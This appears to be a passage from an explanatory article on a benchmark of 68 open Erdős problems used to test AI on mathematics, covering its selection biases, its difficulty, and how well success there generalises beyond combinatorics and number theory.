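Erdős problems suit AI because most have short, precise statements that need few definitions, which makes them easy to put in a prompt or translate into Lean. Bloom's site also collects what people have already tried. In much of mathematics, by contrast, a researcher may spend years finding the right definition or deciding what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests only the ability to solve questions that somebody has already asked.

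Bloom had criticised using his site as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and how much work people have done on them. His list of 68 conjectures addresses part of this criticism but reflects his own taste. Seven of them, for instance, are about *Sidon sets*, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. One new idea about Sidon sets could conceivably settle several conjectures at once and make a model look much more capable.

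But a problem can be short to state and still be hard, as R(5,5) is. Specialists have worked on some of the listed questions for decades, and Bloom picked from those that were still open after months of attempts with AI. In that respect the benchmark is harder than a typical sample of open problems. AI has also produced results far from Erdős's interests, including the genuine solutions in qtBench and October manuscripts in algebra and computer science.

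Combinatorics nevertheless seems unusually well suited to AI. Jin and colleagues found that AI made a substantive contribution to 11.7% of the combinatorics papers they reviewed, compared with 2.2% of papers on partial differential equations. They can't tell how much of the gap comes from the mathematics and how much from differences in who uses AI and who admits to it. Success on Erdős problems is good evidence about precisely stated questions in combinatorics and number theory, but weaker evidence about fields where stating the question is most of the work.
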